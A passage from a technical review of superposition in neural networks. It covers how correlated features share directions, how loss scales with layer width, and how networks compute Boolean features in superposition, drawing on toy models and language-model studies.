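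Interference helps when it comes from features that tend to be active at the same time as the one the network is rebuilding. If the values of n features vary in only m independent ways, a linear network with m dimensions can rebuild all n exactly. The interference on feature i then equals (1 − |w_i|²)x_i, the part of the signal that the feature's own direction w_i does not supply. In the simplest example, two features always have equal values and |w_i|² is 1/2, so half of each output comes from the feature itself and half from its partner.

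Real text only approximates this condition, because a few broad patterns, such as the topic of a passage, account for much but not all of the variation in which words appear. The ReLU can remove part of the remaining error.

Using correlations also takes smaller weights. A network that filters out interference with a ReLU needs |w_i|² close to 1 for every feature it stores, so these squared lengths add up to about n, the number of features. In the linear solution, they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are 10,000 and 1,000. *Weight decay*, a common training method that keeps shrinking the weights, therefore favors helpful overlap, as does a layer with few dimensions relative to the number of features.

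Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, much as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, so six dimensions are exactly enough for all 12 features. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction and the features no longer formed a circle.

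The networks trained on Wikipedia showed both mechanisms. With 200 dimensions, related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, with seasonal words near the months they accompany. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the month features, even though no two of their directions were orthogonal.

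The word "Beatles" shows how the mechanisms combine. When it was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed almost none of it. In real passages, the network's reconstruction explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" near zero.

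With this kind of storage, the network reconstructs a word partly from the words that usually appear with it, so it tends to miss the word in an unusual context. Prieto and colleagues found that the network could reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, only among other weather terms. Even words with less than 30% of their variance explained fell into sensible clusters, so a direction close to those of related words is weak evidence that a network has stored the particular word.

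A word's frequency affects whether its representation overlaps with those of its neighbors. As the researchers widened the layer, the representations of the months became nearly orthogonal, while those of the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. This agrees with the results for artificial bundles of correlated features, which took separate directions whenever there was room.

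The amount of helpful overlap depends on the length of the passages, which the experimenters chose. Longer passages contain more active words and stronger shared patterns, and Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout then reproduces more of the network's output. Twenty paragraphs joined together are a poor model of what a language model represents at a single token, but the main results also appeared with shorter passages from another collection of web text and in a small transformer. However, the transformer's task was to list the words it had already read, which rewards storage more directly than predicting the next word does.

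### Circles in language models

Language models contain similar shapes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent weekdays and months in circles, on many layers but not all (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles from word counts. For words i and j, they start from a quantity close to

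log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding both words in the same stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. For two features of equal frequency, this is log(q/p²), which is zero when they are independent. Among the months, the value depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then the row above shifted by one place, and the principal components of such a table are waves. The slowest wave completes one cycle a year and gives month i the coordinates cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), which trace a circle.

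The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The theory also predicts the smaller ripples around the circle, which makes the match stronger evidence than a visual resemblance alone. However, the proofs cover only word embeddings, and the theory does not explain how a language model changes its representations in context.

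A model's activations can contain a circle that the model doesn't use to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes three months after June. The model was almost always right when the answer fell in the same year but did poorly when the count passed December. A model that rotated around the circle would do equally well on both.

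### Three meanings of correlation

Researchers can mean three different things when they call features or skills correlated. *Co-occurrence* means that two features are active together in the data more often than chance would predict. *Similarity* means that two directions in a trained network have a positive overlap. *Dependence* means that one task requires another, as long division requires subtraction.

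Co-occurrence does not guarantee similarity, as the correlated pairs at right angles show, and words can have similar embeddings without appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months appearing together, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute the circle to the many other words whose use varies by season, which together reveal the time of year. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August".

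A task can also create similar directions when the data contain no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell which way one American city lies from another, showing it each pair at most once. The network learned a map of the cities, and a linear readout fitted to some of them explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the others. Removing the coordinates from the network cut its accuracy from 98% to 22%.

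Unlike the other two relations, dependence has a direction. Long division requires subtraction, but not the reverse. Co-occurrence counts are poor evidence of dependence. "December" helps the toy network rebuild "Christmas", but a wider network could store either without the other. Skills are more complicated because their directions in parameter space can overlap negatively. Progress on one skill then undoes progress on another, whether or not either depends on the other.

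### What independence leaves out

The basic network of Elhage and colleagues and the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues both assume independent features. Chen and colleagues instead allow exactly one active feature per input, which makes all features mutually exclusive. Both assumptions simplify the mathematics but exclude the cases in which overlap helps.

Correlations between features also affect estimates of interference. The earlier figure of 0.24 for 300 active features assumed contributions with random signs. If the active features all belong to one topic and their contributions all have the same sign, the total is about 4.2. This can help reconstruct a feature from that topic when it is present, but it produces a large false signal when the feature is absent. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because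 concepts are related.

A total loss that adds up each skill's loss, weighted by the skill's frequency, has no term for examples that need two skills at once, such as an arithmetic problem written in French. A network that can do the arithmetic but cannot read French may do no better on such a problem than a network with neither skill.

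## How loss falls with width when features overlap

A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions makes errors, and widening the layer reduces them. The loss falls slowly if most of the error comes from features the network has dropped, and faster if it comes from interference between features it has kept. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues measured both cases using Elhage and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder with independent features, then looked for the second case in language models.

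### Weak and strong superposition

In these experiments all errors count equally, and features differ only in how often they are active. An active feature takes a value between 0 and 2, and each input has one active feature on average.

In *weak superposition*, the network represents about as many features as it has dimensions and leaves out the rest. In *strong superposition*, it represents every feature, and their directions overlap. Without intervention, a trained network falls somewhere between the two depending on the data, so the researchers used weight decay to control the degree of superposition. Ordinary weight decay eliminates the less useful features, while negative weight decay keeps all of them by pushing every feature vector toward length one. In weak superposition, the trained vectors have lengths near 0 or near 1, which makes it easy to count the features a network represents.

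The loss in weak superposition comes from the ignored features. The mean square of an active value is 4/3, so if the network stores the m most common features perfectly, the loss is

L = 4/3 × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_n)

For 1,000 features with α = 1, this gives 0.81 at a width of 10 and 0.41 at a width of 100, so a tenfold increase in width only halves the loss. If α is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions, the sum falls in proportion to m^(−(α−1)), the same dependence on the data exponent as in models of discrete skills. With α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by 29%. The loss follows a power law only when the feature frequencies do.

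Strong superposition removes most of this dependence on the data. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, using feature frequencies that fell exponentially, linearly, or as a power law with α = 1.2. They fitted the loss with 1/m^(α_m), where m is the width and α_m is the *width exponent*, and found exponents of 1.01, 0.89 and 1.0 for the three distributions. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss for all three. At equal width, the networks in strong superposition also had the lower loss.

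### From overlap to loss

When a single feature is active, it interferes with every other feature in proportion to their overlap, and the loss includes the square of any interference that passes through the ReLU. The Welch bound on the mean squared overlap is about 1/m, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 1/√m.

Making the layer four times as wide halves these overlaps. If the negative biases also halve, so do the false signals that get past the ReLU and the amount the biases subtract from the active feature. Every squared error then falls to a quarter, so the loss is proportional to 1/m. This argument assumes that the arrangement of features stays the same apart from rescaling. It does not show that this arrangement is the best one, and Liu and colleagues did not solve for the best weights.

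The number of dimensions, m, also limits how many features can have such small overlaps. At most m(m + 1)/2 vectors can all overlap equally at the Welch bound. In the trained networks, roughly m²/2 of the more common features had vectors longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap was close to the bound. The rarer features had shorter vectors and overlapped more.

In the worst case, the loss on these crowded features does not shrink at all until the layer is wide enough to move them into the first group. Their total is then proportional to the combined frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2, which falls as m^(−2(α−1)). The measured width exponents approximately follow

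α_m = the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1)

so the exponent stays near 1 until α exceeds about 1.5.

This rule is an observation, and it is puzzling because it gives the faster of two rates, whereas a sum of two falling power laws eventually follows the slower one. Liu and colleagues suggest that when feature frequencies fall more steeply, training concentrates on the common features and leaves most of the error on the rare ones, but they cannot predict where the change occurs. They also trained networks wide enough for m²/2 to exceed the number of features. The exponent was again about 1 for α below 1.5, but above that it rose less than the rule predicts. The evidence for the 1/m law is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the formula at large α.

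### The test on language models

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They took each token's direction from the *output head*, the network's final matrix, which has one row of m numbers per token. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the last activation vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They tested models from the OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

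Every token had a row of nonzero length, although the vocabularies are far larger than the widths, so the toy model's criterion for strong superposition was met. Token frequencies in four text collections followed power laws with α close to 1, within the range where the toy model's width exponent is 1. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were so noisy that the researchers did not fit a line.

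Language models minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error, so the 1/m law needs a separate argument here. Suppose the last activation vector is exactly the row w_i of the correct token, scaled to length one. If z_j is the score of token j, the loss is

L = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(z_j − |w_i|))

For small scores, e^(z_j) is approximately 1 + z_j + z_j²/2. The sum of the z_j depends on which tokens can replace one another in text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like". Liu and colleagues expect this sum to be independent of width. The squared terms are proportional to the squared overlaps, so they contribute a loss that falls as 1/m.

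The researchers then measured the models' losses on the four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^(α_m) + a constant

with one C and one exponent for all models. Each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection had its own constant, which absorbs the unpredictability of the text and other effects unrelated to size. The fitted width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to 1 but more than two of the stated errors below it.

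The 1/m fall in overlap is a weaker test than it may seem, because random unit vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. In the toy networks, most trained vectors had more uniform overlaps than random ones. The average overlap alone cannot show whether the same is true in a language model.

### From width to parameters

Published scaling laws usually relate loss to the number of parameters N, so comparing them with the toy model requires converting N to width m. Liu and colleagues found that N is proportional to m^2.52 among the Chinchilla models, so a loss that falls as 1/N^(α_N) falls as 1/m^(2.52 α_N). With the replicated size exponent of 0.35, the width exponent is 0.88 ± 0.06. A width exponent of exactly 1 would correspond to a size exponent of 1/2.52, or about 0.40.

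The number 2.52 comes from how engineers scale a model's depth with its width. Each transformer layer has about 12m² weights, so N grows as m² if depth stays fixed and as m³ if depth grows in proportion to width. The same 1/m law would give a size exponent of 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

These results support an explanation of the output head better than they support a mechanism for the whole network. The measured overlaps all come from one matrix, and the cross-entropy argument assumes that the earlier layers have already produced the right activation vector. Wider models usually have more layers too, so the fitted effect of width includes any improvement from the extra layers. Shi and colleagues define superposition as overlapping directions together with a decoder that can recover each feature to a given accuracy, but nonzero rows in the output head establish only the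 overlap.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the other layers must contribute to the loss. They suggest writing the size-dependent part as the sum of a width term and a depth term, where depth is the number of layers. They argue that if engineers choose nearly optimal combinations of width and depth, the two terms should be similar in size and shrink together, so the fitted exponent stays near 1. In that case, an exponent near 1 is little help in working out how much of the loss comes from superposition. Liu and colleagues expect the depth term to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where models have grown mainly by adding layers.

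### When a network stores every feature

The toy networks needed negative weight decay to reach strong superposition reliably. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) instead varied the width and the number of active features, and recorded which features the network kept. They used the same ReLU autoencoder with 10,000 features, which were all equally common at first.

Narrow networks split these identical features into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors close to zero. Guo and colleagues call this *partial representation*. The second group shrinks as the width increases and disappears at a *critical width* m*, where the network reaches *full representation*. Even below m*, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so partial representation differs from the ideal case of weak superposition.

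The transition depends on whether a feature costs more to drop or to store. Let E be the mean number of active features per input. If the network drops a feature and outputs its mean value instead, the average squared error is

(4/3)E/n − (E/n)²

This does not depend on the width. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, it is about 0.0066.

Interference adds noise to each stored feature's readout. The noise has a variance of about (4/3)E/m, because E features are active, their values have a mean square of 4/3, and the squared overlaps average 1/m. Only about E of the n outputs should be nonzero. To keep the rest at zero, the bias has to be about √(2 ln(n/E)) noise standard deviations below zero.

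The same bias lowers the outputs of active features. Longer vectors can compensate for part of this, but they raise each output in proportion to its value while the bias subtracts a fixed amount. For values spread evenly between 0 and 2, a quarter of the squared bias remains as error. A feature is active with probability E/n, so its average error is roughly

(E/n) × (1/4) × 2 ln(n/E) × (4/3)E/m = (2/3)E² ln(n/E)/(mn)

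which is the formula that Guo and colleagues derive for a network well above the critical width.

The cost of storing falls with width and the cost of dropping does not. The two become comparable when m is of the order of

m* ~ E log(n/E)

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the critical width E log(n/E) is 50 × ln 200, or about 265, up to a constant factor. A layer of about that width can therefore hold all 10,000 features, or nearly 38 per dimension. Setting the two formulas equal gives 133, but the storage formula is accurate only well above the critical width, so 133 is no more reliable than 265. E log(n/E) matches the number of measurements needed in compressed sensing.

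The loss behaves differently on each side of the transition. The values below are per-feature averages, computed from the formulas for n = 10,000.

| | Well below the critical width | Well above it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate loss | (4/3)E/n | (2/3)E² ln(n/E)/(mn) |
| With E = 50 | 0.0067 | 0.00088 at m = 1,000 |
| With E = 100 | 0.0133 | 0.0031 at m = 1,000 |
| Effect of doubling the width | Small | Halves the loss |

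The trained networks followed both trends. The 1/m law therefore applies once a layer is wide enough to store everything, and below that point extra width helps much less. The dependence on E is harder to reconcile with the earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that the loss was roughly proportional to E. But they used only 1,000 features, with at most about 7.5 active, and the formula above assumes that E is large.

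It is unclear whether language models are wider or narrower than the critical width. The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues gives an upper limit of 300 active features out of 34 million, and at that limit E ln(n/E) is about 3,500. The critical width is this number times an unknown constant, so it could easily be above or below the width of Qwen3-32B, which is 5,120. The most direct evidence that Guo and colleagues cite is an experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a width of order E log(n/E), the loss of these networks stopped at a floor caused by dropped features.

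When feature frequencies are uneven, dropping feature i adds only about (4/3)p_i to the loss, so a network that is short of space drops the rarest features first and stores them last. The critical width therefore rises with α. At a given width, however, the total loss is lower than with equal frequencies, because common features take up more of the space and receive less interference. Since there is less interference to filter out, common features have less negative biases and shorter vectors.

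These results cover only moderately uneven feature frequencies. In one of the main experiments α was 0.2, which makes the most common of 10,000 features about six times as frequent as the rarest. With α = 1, as in the token counts, the ratio would be 10,000. The theory gives accurate numbers only when frequencies are nearly equal, so it cannot be used to calculate how wide a layer must be to hold the rarest features of language.

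### Loss over training time

Sharing dimensions also changes how the loss falls during training. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that learns to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed number, i^(−b) for feature i. A larger b makes rare features matter less to the output.

In the version without a bottleneck, each feature has its own dimension and the network learns its multiplier independently. The rate of learning is proportional to the feature's frequency, so after time t the network has learned the features up to a rank of about t^(1/α). Most of the remaining loss comes from features beyond that rank. Adding them up gives a loss that falls as t^(−α_S), with

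α_S = (α + 2b − 1)/α

With α = 1.1 and b = 0, the step exponent is 0.09, so doubling the training time lowers the loss by only 6%. The trained networks matched this formula closely.

The other version compresses the features into 128 to 512 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. The network learns a transformation in this smaller space, then recovers the features using a bias and a ReLU. The step exponent was about 1 for every α and b that Chen and colleagues tried, so doubling the training time roughly halved the loss. The random matrix mixes common and rare features, and the errors on all of them fell together. By contrast, the network without a bottleneck had learned only about 400 features at one point in training.

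The reported speedup of more than ten times is the ratio of the exponents, not a tenfold saving in training time. The advantage lasts only through the middle of training because the compressed network eventually reaches a loss it cannot reduce.

The version without a bottleneck also has no bias or ReLU, so the comparison does not isolate the bottleneck's effect. Simplified linear versions help explain why the model learns features at similar rates, but an exponent near 1 appeared only with the bias and the ReLU. Chen and colleagues do not derive the value 1, and it differs from the exponent of about 0.28 to 0.37 at which language models' loss falls with data.

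### Fixed exponents and model shape

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute this slower fall to the softmax function. Once a model's predictions become confident, they argue, its gradients shrink in a way that makes the loss fall as the inverse cube root of training time. Their position paper combines this with the width law and a similar law for the number of layers ℓ:

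L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L0

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all steps. The proposal is that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that data and architecture affect only the coefficients.

The formula also relates loss to the number of parameters, N, which is approximately 12m²ℓ. For a given N, the loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term. Width and depth then grow in proportion, so N grows as m³ and the loss falls as 1/N^(1/3). In this account, superposition causes two thirds of the loss that depends on model size, and the layers cause the other third.

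Liu and Gore fitted the formula to existing results from the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. The time law has the best support. When they let its exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

The evidence for separate width and depth terms is weaker. The Pythia fit estimated three coefficients from only six models, and the researchers call it less conclusive. The Farseer models keep width and depth in fixed proportion, so a fit to them cannot distinguish the two terms. The Chinchilla results cover more shapes, but the fit excluded models trained on too little data. Fixing the exponents in advance shows that these values are compatible with the data, but it doesn't test whether other values fit better. The main alternative explanation is that the exponents come from the statistics of the data, and Liu and Gore accept that this may describe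 early training.

In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models of the same size but different shapes. They measured how strongly a trained network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs and how much the responses to different inputs overlap. They call this overlap *gradient superposition* and summarize strength and overlap in one number, F. A large F does not mean that a layer stores many features.

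They first trained a small autoencoder with two dimensions on datasets of 3 to 40,000 examples. Its test loss and F rose and fell together, both peaking at 500 examples. They then trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Among models of equal size, those with lower loss tended to have lower F, and the correlation was at least 0.95 at every size from 10 million parameters up. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative.

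Sun and colleagues interpret a high F as a sign that a network amplifies its errors. They prove such a connection for linear regression with noisy data, but for language models they have only the correlation. Among models with the best shape for their size, parameter count alone predicted validation loss better than F did. The small autoencoder is another reason for caution about F, because with the most training data it did slightly worse than a constant output, which has an F of zero.

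The depth of their best shapes grew as N^0.46 and the width as about N^0.27, whereas Liu and Gore's formula implies N^(1/3) for both. Over the sizes tested, the ratio of width to depth would fall by a factor of about 2.6 instead of staying constant. This is a small change under the formula, because Liu and Gore calculate that the ratio for Chinchilla models could be anywhere from 20 to 180 with less than a 5% increase in the reducible loss.

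## Storing a feature versus computing with it

The toy networks so far mostly have to reproduce their inputs. A skill requires the network to produce something that was not in its input. For example, to recognize an arithmetic problem written in French, it has to combine two stored features, "French" and "arithmetic", into a third that is active only when both are. A layer *computes in superposition* if it computes more new features than it has neurons.

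Suppose a layer stores 1,000 Boolean features, each equal to 0 or 1, and only a few are active at a time. The next layer has to compute the AND of pairs of features, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. One neuron can do this for one pair:

ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)

Computing with every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons at one neuron per pair. Storing the results takes far fewer neurons. If the number of active features is fixed, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that a layer can store G Boolean features in a width of order log G. Doubling the width then squares the number of features the layer can hold.

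### Why computing costs more

Computing cannot always be done with so few resources. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved this for a family of Boolean tasks in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Each task is an ordered list of G pairs of features, and the network has to output the AND of every pair on the list. The same architecture must handle any such list, with only its parameters changing.

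An activation vector has to record only which features are active on one input, but the parameters have to record which two features belong to each output. The proof counts the possible tasks, each defined by a list of these pairs. Any two different lists give different outputs on some input, so each list needs its own parameter setting. B bits allow 2^B settings, so B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists. With n features, each output has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so it needs about log₂(n²/2) bits. The table applies this count to a network with as many features as ANDs and a single square matrix of 8-bit weights.

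| Number of features, and of ANDs | Bits per AND | Minimum width |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.9 | 49 |
| 100,000 | 32.2 | 635 |
| 10 million | 45.5 | About 7,500 |

In general, computing G features requires at least a constant times G log G bits of parameters. If the number of layers and the bits per parameter are fixed, the width must be at least a constant times √(G log G). A network of width m can therefore compute at most a constant times m²/log m features, although it can store exponentially many.

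The bound also holds for networks that make some mistakes. If one parameter setting worked for two lists and was wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs for each, the two lists would agree on at least 1 − 2ε of the inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore count only lists that differ on more than 2ε of the inputs, which still leaves enough lists to give the same growth rate. Shi and colleagues point out that this error rate covers only inputs that activate one of the listed pairs. If the list is short, a network that always outputs zero would be right on most other inputs.

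Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound. It computes any list without error using about √G log G neurons, G log² G parameters and a constant number of layers. In the simplest case, each feature belongs to at most one pair. Each output has a random set of neurons with a bias of −1, and both of its features connect to every neuron in the set with weight 1. If both features are active, these neurons output 1. The sets of different outputs overlap, which creates noise, but averaging over a set reduces the noise and a threshold then removes it. Features that belong to many pairs need a different scheme, which assigns the random sets to features instead of outputs.

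The basic construction allows only two active features per input. Allowing v active features multiplies the width by about v × 2^v × log n. For ten active features, the first two factors multiply to 10,240. For 300, the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues reported for the average token in Claude 3 Sonnet, their product has more than 90 digits. The lower bound does not show that this increase is necessary, but the construction clearly does not model a layer with hundreds of active features.

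### Computing every pair at once

A single fixed task can require far fewer neurons than a whole family of tasks. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the AND of every pair of n features with fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound would require. The two results are compatible because, when the task is fixed, the parameters don't have to specify which task in the family to compute.

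Each neuron takes its input from a random subset of the features, which includes each feature with probability r. The weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so the neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active. A readout computes the AND of two features by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. In a layer of m neurons, there are on average mr² such neurons.

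The noise comes from other active features in the same subsets. The table shows its average effect for k active features, with m = 10,000 and r = 0.05. At these values, each pair of features shares about 25 neurons.

| State of the pair | Average readout | With k = 3 | With k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 + (k − 2)r | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| One active | (k − 1)r | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Neither active | kr − 1 + (1 − r)^k | 0.01 | 0.36 |

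When only three features are active, 10,000 neurons can compute the AND of every pair of 1,000 features. That is 499,500 ANDs, or about 50 per neuron. The readouts are close to the correct values, which are 1 for a pair with both members active and 0 for a pair with one or neither active. With 20 active features, the readout for a pair with only one active member is almost the same as for a true AND.

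The noise is small only if kr is well below 1. But r must also be somewhat larger than 1/√m, or a pair will share too few neurons to average over. Together, these conditions require k to be well below √m, which is 100 in this example. With 300 active features, the layer would need far more than 90,000 neurons.

These figures are averages, and some pairs with unlucky connections do worse. To guarantee an error below ε for every pair and every sufficiently sparse input, Hänni and colleagues set r to log² n/√m, which requires a width of order log⁸ n/ε². For large n, this width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the guarantee is much less useful at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and a constant factor of one, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times the number of pairs.

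The calculation so far assumes that each input feature has its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer can read each feature along its direction as part of the same matrix multiplication. The readout errors add to the noise, and the width has to grow roughly as √n.

Errors also accumulate when such layers follow one another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate them with *error-correction layers*, which bring the stored values closer to 0 or 1. A network of width m can then reproduce a Boolean circuit of width m^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible share of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

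### The dispute over compressed computation

Both constructions use weights that the researchers designed. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a small network that seemed to learn something similar through training. It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. They called this *compressed computation*.

The naive solution gives one neuron each to 50 features and ignores the other 50. Half of an ignored feature's values are negative, and for those the correct output is zero. The rest have a mean square of 1/3, so ignoring an active feature gives a mean squared error of 1/6. Because only half the features are ignored, the naive loss, divided by the probability that a feature is active, is half of that, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, apparently by spreading its neurons over all 100 features.

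Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an accident of the design. The network had a residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons and adds it to the output. Braun and colleagues had also embedded the features along random, slightly overlapping directions in 1,000 dimensions, so the residual connection leaked a little of each feature into the others. The neurons could lower the loss by canceling these leaks. Their real target was

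ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the leaks to cancel.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer did better than the naive solution. To test whether the leaks might only have helped training find a good solution that would then work without them, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its loss rose at once to the naive level or above. In another series of networks, the advantage grew with the size of M up to a point and then shrank. These tests are strong evidence that the loss advantage came from M, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the network used M. Weights they built by hand from M also beat the naive solution, but by less than the trained weights did.

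In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and trained the same 50 neurons to minimize the average fourth power of the error. With squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the rest. It learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power and with every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

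The exponent matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to a sum of squares, while a hundred errors of 0.06 add 0.36. With fourth powers, the single error adds 0.0625 and the hundred small ones add only 0.0013.

The learned weights resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values of one feature onto another feature's neurons, the largest output was always that of the second feature. They also replaced all the weights with a formula that used the learned sets and three adjustable numbers, and the loss rose by only 13%.

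The naive solution has a loss 28 times that of the trained network. Because the loss uses the fourth power of the error, this corresponds to errors about 2.3 times as large. The shared solution also systematically outputs only about 81% of the correct value for an active feature, because shrinking every output reduces the leakage into inactive features.

The original result therefore no longer counts as evidence of computation in superposition, but a result from a modified version of the same network does. Heimersheim co-authored all three papers, so this is mostly one group correcting and extending its own work. Some outside support comes from a concurrent study by Gibson, described by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a one-layer network learned similar codes for a different task, identifying which inputs are active.

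### What gradient descent finds

Networks can learn to compute in superposition with an ordinary squared-error loss. Elhage and colleagues had used this loss to train a network to output the absolute values of sparse features. Computing these separately would take two neurons per feature, one for each sign, but the network shared its neurons among several features. Unlike that network, the compressed-computation network has no ReLU on its outputs. This may be why squared error favors the naive solution there, much as linear autoencoders cannot reduce their squared error by storing extra features.

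Training can also find circuits unlike the designed ones. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute every pairwise AND and found dense circuits instead of the sparse connections that Hänni and colleagues had proposed. By contrast, Shi and colleagues report that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit did find a designed mechanism in two-layer networks that had learned particular lists of ANDs. The signs of the weights showed that pairs of features fed shared sets of neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's construction.

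Gradient descent can therefore find weights that compute in superposition, at least in networks with one or two layers and very sparse inputs. No general theory predicts when it will. These toy networks also cannot show whether training language models with cross-entropy loss favors sharing neurons in hidden layers.

### Do language models compute this way?

Being able to read a computed feature from a language model is weak evidence that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features readable when the inputs are sparse. The readout adds the outputs of the neurons to which both features connect with the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so those neurons have a higher average output after the ReLU. Nobody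 trained this layer to compute any AND, and no later layer uses the results.

A better test is to look for a side effect of computation in superposition. If a model removes interference between layers, it should respond more strongly to a disturbance along one feature's direction than to an equal one along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They rotated activation vectors in an early layer and measured how far they had to rotate them before the activations near the end of the model changed substantially. Most of their candidate feature directions came from pairs of matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

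An exponent summarizes the results. It is 2 if the model treats mixtures like single directions and higher if the model is less sensitive to mixtures. In six language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent was about 2.3 for the matched-sentence directions and about 2 for the controls, which were random directions and principal components.

An exponent of 2.3 is a small effect. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a disturbance only about 5% larger than either direction alone (a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3)). The exponent was also above 2 for directions the researchers found by searching for the strongest response. Those results are weaker evidence, because the search itself favors directions that are more sensitive than their mixtures.

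The difference from the controls suggests that the models favor some meaningful directions, as they would if they were correcting errors. But a network with separate neurons for each feature could respond the same way, so the test cannot show that a language model computes more features than it has neurons.

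## Discrete skills learned in order of frequency

If a network used separate parameters for every skill, its loss would depend only on which skills it had learned. Michaud and colleagues built their quantization model on this simplification. They call the units of knowledge *quanta*, after the energy quanta of physics. A quantum might retrieve one fact or carry out one algorithm, so it corresponds to a skill in this report.

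In the basic version of the model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and each example depends on at most one skill. The network learns skills from most to least frequent, and the frequencies follow the power law p_i ∝ i^(−α).

### From frequencies to exponents

Let the loss on an example be b if the network lacks the relevant skill and a if it has it. A network that has learned the n most common skills then has an average loss of

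L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum of i^(−α) over all ranks beyond n is close to the integral of x^(−α) from n to infinity, which is n^(−(α−1))/(α − 1). The reducible part of the loss therefore falls as n^(−(α−1)). α must be above 1, because otherwise the sum over infinitely many skills is infinite. The same sum gave the loss in weak superposition, where a layer stores its most common features and drops the rest.

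The exponents depend on how many skills a network can learn with a given amount of each resource.

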